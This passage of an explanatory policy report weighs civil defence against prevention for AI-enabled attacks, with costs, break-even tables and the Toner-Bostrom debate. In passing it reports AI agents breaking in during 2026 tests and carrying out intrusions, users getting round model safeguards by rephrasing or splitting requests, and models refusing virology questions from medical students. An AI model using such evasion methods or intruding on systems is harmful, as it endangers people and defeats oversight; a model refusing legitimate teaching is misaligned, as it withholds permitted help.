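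For a hospital, the equivalent is a printed summary for every inpatient, renewed each day, with medicines, doses, allergies and recent results. Printing two sheets each for 500 patients takes 1,000 sheets a day, which costs little. Staff also need blank forms, telephone numbers on paper, and a practice day without computers about once a year. Newer nurses and doctors may never have worked that way, just as the Spanish ambulance crews had not used their old radios. Staff can use paper while the computers are being restored, but it is slower and less safe, so it can't replace restoration.

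### Several days offline

A household needs enough supplies to get through a few days when the taps, cards and phones don't work. Drinking water comes first. At three litres per person per day, two people need 30 litres for five days. They also need food that doesn't require cooking, and cash in small notes because shops may not be able to give change. A battery or crank radio will pick up official announcements when the mobile network has failed. Each person should have a written list of medicines, doses and important telephone numbers. Battery lamps are much safer than candles, and nobody should run a generator or barbecue indoors, because the carbon monoxide can kill, as it did during the Iberian blackout.

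A town has to provide what households can't store. For 20,000 people, five days of drinking water is 300,000 litres, or ten large tanker loads. If half the residents have their own supply, five loads are enough. Shops need a way to sell by hand from a printed price list, and the council needs an agreement with a bank or cash carrier to supply banknotes if the cash machines stop. At least one petrol station needs a generator so that it can still pump fuel for ambulances, water tankers and other generators. People who can't call 112 need somewhere to go for help, such as a fire station with a radio link to the ambulance service.

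Power for medical equipment is the hardest need to meet. Portable oxygen machines run for two to eight hours on a battery, as Castro-Delgado and colleagues note, so a patient would need 15 to 60 charged batteries for five days. Few patients could keep that many at home. The town therefore needs a building with a generator where these patients can stay. A generator that burns 20 litres of fuel an hour would use 2,400 litres in five days. The town also needs to know who the patients are and how to fetch them. The fire station should keep a paper list of their names and addresses, because the health service's database may have failed too.

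## What are governments building now, and what does it cost?

European governments are rebuilding civil defence, mostly by changing laws, listing existing shelter space and telling households to store supplies. Sweden's national civil defence budget is about $100 per resident a year, almost seven times what the United States spent at its Cold War peak. Most programmes against pandemics, drones and cyberattacks cost under $5 per person. Whether any of them is worth the money depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows.

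### Sweden and Finland

Sweden and Finland follow a model called total defence, in which the armed forces, civil authorities, firms and households all have wartime duties. Everyone aged 16 to 70 who lives in Sweden must contribute if war comes. Some would serve in the armed forces, and most would keep doing their jobs. Others would be civil conscripts, whom the government has recently started to enlist again for rescue work and power repairs. Once the government declares a heightened alert, it can requisition private property.

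The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency coordinates the country's civil defence but can't command the other agencies. Since 2022, Sweden has divided this work into 12 sectors, such as energy and food, and by area into municipalities, counties and larger regions. Officials haven't settled how the two structures fit together. Under one interpretation, the energy sector has to keep electricity flowing, while the regions decide who gets it first in a shortage.

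During the Cold War, Sweden contracted many firms to keep producing certain goods or switch to others. This was easier when most firms operated under national rules and the state ran the railways and telephones. A recent public inquiry proposed new "security-of-supply contracts", partly voluntary and partly compulsory, that would be compatible with EU law. For now, business owners have a 2026 edition of the civil defence brochure, which stresses keeping essential trade and production going.

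Finland dismantled less of its civil defence after the Cold War. It kept emergency stocks of grain, fuel and medicines, and companies in each sector still plan with the authorities. Large new buildings must include a shelter. In 2023 the government counted about 50,500 shelters, with room for 4.8 million of the country's 5.6 million people.

*Civil Defence in Europe* (Edwards, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026), a report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), treats the Nordic countries as the model but finds that even they are struggling to carry out their reforms. It calls Europe "a patchwork of resilience", in which some countries have durable systems and others have chronic weaknesses. This is a judgement, because governments have never agreed on a minimum level of resilience to measure against. The IISS also worked with the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which may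 have led it to use Sweden as the standard. But the finding fits the differences in shelter space, which covers about 86 per cent of people in Finland and less than 1 per cent in Germany.

### The EU, Germany, Poland and the Baltic states

The European Union's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 lists 30 actions, including minimum preparedness requirements for all member states and advice to keep 72 hours of supplies. By July 2026, 14 member states had issued their own versions of the advice, according to *Not Just an Addendum* (Kovalčíková and Spatafora, 2026), a paper from the EU's security research institute. The EU has little power to go further, since preparedness is a national responsibility. Eight northern countries want it to plan for war as well as floods and fires, but France, Italy and others in the south are sceptical.

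Germany's interior ministers agreed on 4 December 2026 to prepare underground stations, car parks and similar places as shelters from attacks, including drone attacks, rather than build new bunkers. The next step is a nationwide list of such places, but the federal government and the states are still arguing about who will pay to equip them, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IMK in Hamburg*. *Dobrindt plant digitale Infos zu Schutzräumen* notes that the plan had already been under discussion for more than four years. The ministers also agreed on a draft counter-drone strategy that includes buying equipment jointly.

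The shelter plan is cheap and quick compared with building new shelters, and a car park with a thick ceiling gives good protection against a drone. But relying on existing buildings can leave some areas short of shelter. The American survey of fallout shelters in the 1960s, which also relied on existing buildings, found 2.5 spaces per resident in major cities but fewer than 0.4 elsewhere, according to GAO's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971). Even within the cities, most spaces were in business districts rather than where people lived. Only a few German cities have an underground railway, so small towns may need basements or some new construction.

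Poland has gone further in law. Since 2025 it has had to spend at least 0.3 per cent of GDP a year on civil protection and civil defence, with the interior minister in charge. Since 2026 developers have had to provide shelter space in many new buildings, and Estonia introduced a similar rule for large new buildings the same year. These building rules cost the state little, but they add protection only as fast as people put up new buildings. Lithuania and Latvia already send real air-raid alerts and can't wait that long, so they depend mostly on existing basements and the two-wall rule.

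### What households know and store

Sweden posted its latest brochure, *In Case of Crisis or War*, to every household in 2024 and advises people to prepare to manage without help for a week. Finland and the EU recommend three days. Households that can look after themselves for that long leave rescue crews and water tankers free for people who can't.

It is much less clear that people follow the advice. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, nearly three in five EU citizens said they did not feel well prepared for a disaster in their area. The question measured confidence rather than supplies, and some of those who felt prepared may have had no water stored. A survey that asked people how much water they had stored would be more useful to planners, and it could be repeated after each leaflet to see whether the leaflet had worked.

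People also need to know where to shelter, and in July 2026 only one in five Lithuanians did. Swiss local authorities keep shelter allocations up to date but don't tell most residents which shelter is theirs until the security situation requires it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running*. That works for a war that builds up over weeks, but a drone raid may come with only a few minutes' notice, so people need to know in advance. Germany may show shelters in its warning app, but the app won't help if the mobile network is down, so it would be sensible to put signs on the buildings too.

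### NATO's loose 1.5 per cent

In June 2025 NATO's members promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for defence itself and up to 1.5 per cent for related purposes. These purposes include protecting critical infrastructure and networks, civil preparedness and resilience, innovation, and the defence industry. NATO defines them in fewer than 20 words, compared with more than 500 for defence spending.

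Almost any public works project could count as resilience spending. Strengthening a bridge so that it can carry tanks clearly helps defence, but Edwards and colleagues warn that governments may be tempted to count high-speed railways too. Officials may come to judge projects against NATO's seven baseline requirements for resilience, which include energy, food and water, communications, and the ability to handle mass casualties. Kovalčíková and Spatafora write that NATO has so far given no clear guidelines on how to organise this spending.

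The target can be easy to meet. The British government expects to spend 2.6 per cent of GDP on defence in 2027 and 4.1 per cent on "national security" under NATO's new heading. The difference is exactly 1.5 per cent, so Britain expects to meet this part of the pledge eight years early. Sweden's crisis-preparedness budget is about 0.15 per cent of its GDP. If Sweden reaches 1.5 per cent, about nine-tenths of the money will have to come from other budgets, such as roads, power grids and industry.

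Germany's defence budget also includes civil defence, the intelligence services and the protection of government computers, which together add more than €7 billion. That is about €84 a person, though the total doesn't show how much goes to civil defence and how much to intelligence. Such broad categories give governments short of money some flexibility and let each prepare for its own main threat, but they also mean that two countries reporting 1.5 per cent may have bought entirely different things.

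### The costs on one scale

The table converts each programme's cost to dollars per resident per year at roughly 2026 prices. American consumer prices are about 12 times their 1950s level, 11 times their 1962 level and 5 times their 1978 level. Swiss francs are converted at $1.25 each. All figures are rounded, and one-off sums are counted in the year or years they were spent unless the row gives another period.

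| Programme | Main expense | Who pays | Dollars per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil defence, 1950s average | Planning, warning, supplies | Federal government | 4 |
| US civil defence, 1962 peak | Finding and stocking shelters | Federal government | 15 |
| US civil defence, 1978 | Staff and plans | Federal, state and local government | 5 |
| Copying the Soviet programme, 1978 estimates | Staff | Government | 45–70 |
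| A Swiss shelter place for everyone, cost spread over 40 years | Construction | Mostly building owners | 44 |
| Renewing Swiss command posts and similar facilities | Construction | Federal government | 2 |
| Sweden's crisis-preparedness budget, 2026 | Staff and equipment | National government | 100 |
| Poland's legal minimum | Mixed | Government | 85 |
| Denmark's emergency package, 2026 | One-off improvements | National government | 31 |
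| Proposed EU fund for civil protection and health emergencies, 2028–34 | Mixed | EU budget | 4 |
| US medical stockpile | Replacing drugs and equipment | Federal government | 3 |
| US counter-drone grants, 2026–27 | Equipment and training | Federal government | 0.70 |
| Polish cybersecurity investment, spread over five years | Equipment and software | EU and Polish governments | 3 |

**The United States.** In 1961 Time's *All Out Against Fallout* put the past decade's spending at $619 million, or 34 cents per person per year. Officials had asked for far more. *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985), a history written for FEMA, reports that the new civil defence agency first requested $403 million and Congress granted less than $32 million. The agency's director had hurt his case by saying that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion, a figure he made up on the spot. Opponents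 treated that as the price of a barely adequate system and argued that a few million would be wasted.

The argument was wrong, since a cheap siren or a marked basement can save people even if nobody builds the rest. But it hurt civil defence funding for years. Congress did not approve a civil defence request in full until the 1962 budget, during the Berlin crisis, when the programme received $257 million. The following year President Kennedy asked for $757 million and got $128 million. Most of the money had gone on one-off purchases, and later budgets were too small to replace the food in the shelters when it expired.

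The *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* estimated that copying the Soviet civil defence programme in the United States would have cost about $2 billion a year, while Blanchard cites a CIA figure of roughly $3 billion, also from 1978. Staff accounted for three-quarters of the lower estimate, so most of it was upkeep that a government has to pay for every year. Another CIA paper gave $4.5 billion for a programme on which the Soviets spent about 470 million roubles. Wages probably explain much of that gap. The dollar figures are what an American copy would have cost, so they are a poor guide to the burden on the Soviet economy.

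The costs of Swiss shelters are mostly for construction and mostly private. Owners who don't have to build a shelter pay the authorities a fee instead. The government decided to raise this fee from 400–800 francs to 1,400 francs per missing place, which is about what a place costs to build. Spread over 40 years, the age at which the authorities plan to renovate public shelters, that is 35 francs a year per place. In 1957 an American committee proposed spending $25 billion on fallout shelters, about $1,700 per resident in today's money, which is almost the same as the cost of a Swiss place.

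The cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, hold about 880 million francs from these fees, according to Swissinfo. They can spend it on renewing shelters but must use their ordinary budgets if it runs out, according to *Faktenblatt Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025), a factsheet from BABS, the federal civil protection office. Spent evenly over 15 years, the money would come to about 6 francs per resident a year. The federal government separately plans to spend about 220 million francs over 15 years on renewing command posts, rescue bases and protected hospitals, according to BABS.

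Building shelters slowly is much cheaper than building them quickly. The American study from 1978 estimated the cost of two ways to match the Soviet programme. Adding shelters to new buildings over 20 years would have cost the federal government about $22 billion. Building blast and fallout shelters within five years would have cost $65 billion, or about $300 per resident per year in today's prices. The two options would not have given the same protection, and the slower one would have left most people without shelter for a decade or more. A government that expects AI to make attacks easier within a few years has to weigh that delay against paying three times as much.

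Sweden's civil defence budget has risen from 5.7 billion kronor in 2023 to 10.1 billion in 2026. Sweden's spending is about three and a half times as large a share of GDP as American spending was at its peak, but it includes the coast guard, landslide prevention and a new radio network for the emergency services, most of which the American figures leave out. Finland's government asked for an extra €41 million in 2025, or about $8 a head, for civil defence, emergency warnings and border guard ships. That figure understates what Finland spends, because it was an addition to existing budgets and building owners pay for most shelters.

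None of these figures include household spending. Suppose a couple spends $100 on a radio, lamps and water containers that last ten years, and eats the stored food before it goes off. That is $5 per person per year, more than most governments spend on any single item in the lower part of the table.

**The newer threats.** The small sums for pandemics, drones and cyberattacks buy only partial protection. The American counter-drone grants cover selected events and sites. Covering the whole of the hypothetical city in the section on peacetime programmes would cost far more, between $11 and $85 per resident per year if 4 million people lived there and the equipment lasted five years. Most of that would pay for staff. Poland's 2.3 billion złoty for cybersecurity is one of several investment programmes, and it leaves out what hospitals, banks and power companies spend on their own systems. Narrow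 protection against a pandemic can be cheap. The stock of reusable respirators for essential workers described earlier would cost about $1.30 per resident per year.

### When is the money well spent?

American officials described civil defence as insurance, but Blanchard points out that this argument didn't establish how much to spend. Officials used it to defend both Kennedy's large programme and the much smaller ones of the 1970s. A break-even calculation gives at least a rough estimate of how much spending is justified.

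If a country of 100 million people spent $10 per resident on civil defence, the programme would cost $1 billion a year. Economists value saving a life by what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators use similar or somewhat higher figures. At $10 million per life, the programme would have to save an average of 100 lives a year to justify its cost.

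It would do so if there were a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that would kill 20,000 people, and the programme would save half of them:

0.01 × 20,000 × 0.5 = 100 lives a year

The next table shows the most the country should spend per resident per year under other assumptions. In every case, the programme saves half of those who would otherwise have died.

| Deaths without the programme | 10% yearly chance | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
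|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.001 |
| 20,000 | $100 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 2 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |

A $10 programme is just worth its cost if an attack that would kill 20,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the programme is worth only $1. If it is 10 per cent, the country should be willing to spend $100.

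We can't tell from history which of these estimates is right. Suppose the country has gone 50 years without such an attack. The probability of that is about 0.5 per cent if the yearly chance of an attack is 10 per cent, 61 per cent if it is 1 per cent, and 95 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Fifty years without an attack are therefore strong evidence against the highest estimate but hardly help to choose between the other two. They are an even weaker guide if AI is changing the number of people able to carry out an attack.

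Supporters of preparedness often cite much more encouraging ratios of savings to spending. Edwards and colleagues quote a finding by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that each dollar spent on climate resilience saves $13. That figure can't be applied to mass attacks, because storms and floods happen often enough for insurers to count them, but nobody can measure the probability of a mass attack.

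The calculation also assumes that the programme will work in an attack. If there is only a one in four chance that it will, as the state of the American evacuation plans in 1984 would suggest, the yearly chance of attack has to be 4 per cent for the programme to break even. A lower value per life also raises the break-even chance, and British officials use well under half the American figure.

Peacetime uses lower the chance of attack needed to justify the spending. If generators, radios and stored water bought for an attack also saved 50 lives a year in storms and power cuts, those lives would justify half the cost, and a 0.5 per cent chance of attack would be enough to justify the rest. This favours equipment that people use every year over equipment for one rare event. American budget officials took the opposite view in 1975, when they cut civil defence because they thought it had become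 too concerned with peacetime disasters. Congress did not explicitly allow civil defence money to be used for both attacks and peacetime disasters until 1981.

Very large attacks can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. In 1971 the Pentagon estimated that existing fallout shelters would save 18 million to 30 million lives in a nuclear war. The whole programme had cost about $1.7 billion since 1951, or roughly $18 billion in today's money. At $10 million per life, saving 18 million people is worth $180 trillion, so the shelters would have paid for themselves if the chance of war over those two decades had been at least 1 in 10,000. If the estimate was a hundred times too high, because shelters lacked food or people couldn't reach them, the break-even chance would have been 1 in 100, and many people at the time would have put the chance of war higher than that. But the same arithmetic can justify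 almost any budget if someone assumes a large enough attack, so the assumed death toll needs as much checking as the probability.

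## Should governments protect people from attacks or concentrate on preventing them?

Governments need to do both, but the best mix differs between threats. They can rely mainly on protection against cyberattacks if organisations install fixes quickly. For pathogens, they need prevention to delay attacks until countries have enough respirators and clean air. Limits on AI models may delay attackers by only months, while limits on physical materials can last longer. Nobody knows how likely a mass attack is, so the safest purchases are those that are also useful in ordinary years.

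### Protection first

Advocates of protection argue that nobody can keep a dangerous AI capability scarce for long. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between trying to control frontier models, the most powerful at any moment, and trying to control a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Frontier models cost more to build each year, so only a few companies can build them and governments can watch those companies. But a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, and within a couple of years a job that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good laptop.

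Toner compares this with a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants but would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time governments can see what attackers will soon be able to do, and she thinks they should use it for defences such as DNA screening, stocks of protective equipment and help for power and water companies. She also supports short delays in releasing models openly, because they lengthen the buffer.

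Bernardi and colleagues add that safeguards built into models can fail because some developers leave them out, small teams can cheaply remove them from a model they have downloaded, and thieves can steal a model. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users. For example, a model that refuses to discuss virology may hinder terrorists, but it also can't help medical students with the subject.

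Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gives a more political reason in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and that where it is hard, people fight until the strongest rule. He argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not concentrate power, and wants tools that keep people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". In the pandemic he imagines for 2042, filtered air has already cut transmission. The outbreak dies out once 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected.

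The weakness of this position is that governments may waste the buffer. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI models that help novices make known pathogens. Since then, the United States has cancelled much of its mRNA vaccine work and adopted a DNA screening policy that will take almost a year to come fully into force, in October 2027. Open-weight models now catch up in less time than that.

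A buffer can also end suddenly. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how models can gain abilities after their developers finish training and testing them, when users give them more computing time per question or connect them to better tools. One small open-weight model matched a much larger reasoning model this way. An attacker might therefore gain a new ability from a model already on thousands of computers. Toner acknowledges this risk, and says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

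Buterin, a leading advocate of protection, found a similar objection to his view the most compelling: powerful AI may arrive before anyone can build all these defences. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If he became convinced that this was not enough, he would want a drastic form of prevention, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week.

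*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that Vitalik Buterin's plan relies on people choosing to build only defensive technology, when incentives may push them to do otherwise. This is a reasonable worry about private inventors, but it matters less for governments, which can pay for air filters whether or not they are profitable to make.

### Prevention first

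The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom hypothesises that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states. He treats this as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban the research, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal.

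Bostrom's argument depends on a small number of people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million is like this, a country of 50 million has 50 of them. The threat of punishment does not deter them. Bostrom thinks halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because those who remained would probably be enough to carry out an attack. Faster work on defences helps only if a defence is possible, and for some weapons there may be none.

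Nick Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective policing would reliably stop such attacks, and imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of global GDP. For comparison, Sweden spends about $100 per resident on civil defence. The system would take years to build, but the danger might appear within days, so governments would have to start building it before the danger was visible.

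Bostrom does not recommend building the system. He lists serious harms it could cause, such as helping despots stay in power, and does not say whether its benefits outweigh them. He also suggests narrower measures, including background checks for staff in some biological laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

Other advocates of prevention concentrate on AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Toner was answering, want governments to track advanced chips and developers to protect their models from theft and misuse. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that restraining AI will become more disruptive and less popular as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on it. Governments could reduce the disruption by letting people keep using existing models while restraining the development of new ones.

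Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that nuclear controls worked, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They say AI has no such bottleneck, since the methods are well known and rivals catch up within months. To last, controls would have to cover open-weight models and even paid access to strong ones, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat them.

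Controls on how people use a model can also fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. These tricks work less often than they used to, but still fairly often. The legal site Lawfare argues that arbitrary licensing of new models is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer, and a system focused on releases would miss dangers from companies' internal use. The break-ins by AI companies' own agents in 2026 happened during tests, which a licence for public release might not cover.

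These objections are strong against limiting models indefinitely but much weaker against limiting materials, because nobody can download DNA, laboratory equipment or explosives. Ordinary police work can also stop an attack without restricting everyone else, as it may have done with the alleged drone plot against the White House event. Prevention is therefore likely to last longest when it targets materials and known suspects, while limits on models mainly gain time.

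### Is the threat exaggerated?

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is steadily making mass destruction easier for small groups, and warns against relying too much on governance. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause harm, but think that ordinary policy can handle it. In the early days of the internet, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by improving their software and installing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict computers. Automated tools that find flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

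That precedent is reassuring about finding flaws, but less so about AI agents that carry out whole intrusions, as some did in 2026.

Sceptics can also argue that the money would save more lives elsewhere. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, far more than terrorism. Malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 billion a year could save 200,000 lives if the price did not rise. If a civil defence programme cost the same and would save half the victims of an attack that has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, it would save as many lives on average only if the attack would otherwise kill 40 million people.

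Governments spend mostly on their own citizens, and in rich countries few ways of saving lives are as cheap as malaria nets. A drone attack that kills tens of millions is hard to imagine, but COVID-19 killed millions without any attacker. The sceptical argument is therefore much stronger against spending on drone defences in countries far from any war than against preparing for pandemics.

### Who gains when both sides spend more?

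Much of the disagreement is about the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. One common measure is the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what the defender spent. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because attackers can go round it.

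Some researchers argue that when both sides spend more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later. Early on, the attacker finds gaps in the defence. Eventually the defender may cover every point the attacker could strike, and more spending then leaves fewer gaps. AI makes this matter more because it lets both sides fly more drones and search for more software flaws.

**Software.** Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. Attackers can use any flaw they find that defenders have not found and fixed. If each side finds 30, defenders will on average have found nine of the attackers' 30, which leaves 21. The last column of the table assumes that only half of all computers receive each fix, a complication that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out.

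| Flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if every computer gets the fixes | Usable flaws on an average computer if half get each fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

Better searching for software flaws eventually leaves attackers with nothing to exploit if every computer gets the fixes, but if only half do, it keeps helping attackers however good it gets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related point that defenders gain the long-run advantage only if companies invest in defence.

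The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that new AI systems have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Defenders have another advantage, because attackers who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws. But programmers also keep adding new flaws, which the model leaves out.

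**Drones.** Interceptors that each chase one target do not produce this later advantage. In the earlier example, with two interceptors for every drone, 16 per cent of drones get through. That means 16 from a raid of 100 and 160 from a raid of 1,000, even though the defender has bought ten times as many interceptors for the larger raid.

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive swarms might do better, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they called this far from certain. In a simulation of one swarm fighting another, *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that defenders whose weapons had too short a range faced the equivalent of 10 to 100 times as many attackers. The result applies only to that scenario, but it suggests that a city could buy a large defensive swarm and still be badly protected. In peacetime, police work,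 warnings and solid rooms will probably protect most cities better than trying to defeat drones in the air.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work. An attacker has a large advantage at the start, since one successful release can spread everywhere. But defenders gain a great deal once they push the reproduction number below 1. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 50 million are infected. If barriers hold the reproduction number at 1.2 and nothing else changes, about 31 per cent of the population, or 16 million people, will eventually catch the disease. At 0.8, the total is about 5,000.

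An outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. The respirators and air filters that cut this number from 1.2 to 0.8 are therefore far more valuable than the earlier ones, though the earlier ones still give more time to develop a vaccine. An attacker who chose a more contagious pathogen would make it harder to get below 1. Few countries could do so today, which is the best argument for strict controls on dangerous biological materials now.

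### Side effects

Surveillance is the most serious side effect of prevention. Suppose a system monitors 50 million people, 50 of whom are planning mass murder, and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. Police would have 50,000 false suspects, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

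Protection can also involve watching people. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends AI that learns what normal activity looks like and responds to anything unusual. Such a system has to observe a great deal of innocent activity. Wastewater sampling intrudes much less because each sample pools waste from a whole town.

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that a measure needs stronger justification if it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal law-making, and stronger still if more than one of these applies. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A broad ban on AI tools could similarly deprive defenders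 of something they need.

Civil defence can also militarise daily life. Compulsory service, school drills and night-time alerts may make an emergency feel permanent, and a government could use the resulting fear against its critics. Sweden and Finland have combined total defence with stable democracy, so this isn't inevitable, but people there trust their governments more than people in most countries do.

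Cold War critics feared that shelters would make leaders reckless. Today, false security is more likely to come from governments relying on systems nobody has shown to work, such as BioWatch.

Some defensive research also helps attackers. Researchers have to design disguised DNA sequences to test whether screening software catches them. Kapoor and Narayanan want trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI, but a record of what worked would help a terrorist. Such tests are still worth doing under tight security. Air filters and stored water don't carry this risk, which is a good reason to fund them generously.

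### Measures that pay off without an attack

Clean air is probably the best example. The portable cleaners described earlier cost about $16 per pupil. American public schools spend roughly $90 per pupil per school day, so the cleaners would cover their purchase price if they prevented one day's absence for every five or six pupils over their lifetime. Electricity and new filters would raise the break-even figure, but colds and influenza cause far more absence than this every year.

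Backup power keeps ventilators and water pumps running in storms as well as attacks. Buterin favours solar panels and batteries because they provide cheap, clean energy in normal times and make places less dependent on the grid. Fixing software flaws quickly protects hospitals from the ransomware gangs that already attack them. Sequencing wastewater helps doctors track influenza each winter, and DNA screening works whether or not a would-be attacker used AI.

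Interceptors and blast-proof shelters have fewer everyday uses, though Swiss households store wine and tools in their shelters. Governments should be more willing to pay for interceptors and shelters if a hostile country is nearby.

### What evidence would settle the argument?

The dispute between Toner and the advocates of strict controls depends most on the length of the buffer, meaning how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. If the lag grew to several years, limits on the best models would protect people long enough for governments to build defences. If it shrank to a few weeks, governments would need defences in place before each new model appeared.

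Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would test the sceptics' view. If novices with AI completed the core steps several times as often as those without it, the sceptics would have to take the biological threat more seriously. Another small difference would support their view, though it would provide little evidence about trained scientists.

Bostrom's argument would be weaker for biological attacks if trials in real buildings showed that filters and respirators could keep a highly contagious disease from spreading. It would be stronger if someone could realistically design a pathogen that gets past them, or if people stopped using them after a few weeks.

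For software, the most important measure is how quickly hospitals and waterworks install fixes. Gandhi and colleagues propose it as one indicator of resilience, and a government could start collecting the data now. If most sites took months even with money and technical help, the case for holding back the strongest cyber models would be much better.

Foiled plots would be more informative than another quiet decade, especially if investigators published what the plotters lacked. If the plotters had the materials and AI supplied the skill they were missing, the case for limiting AI models would be stronger. If they had the skill but couldn't get the materials, the money would be better spent on controlling materials.
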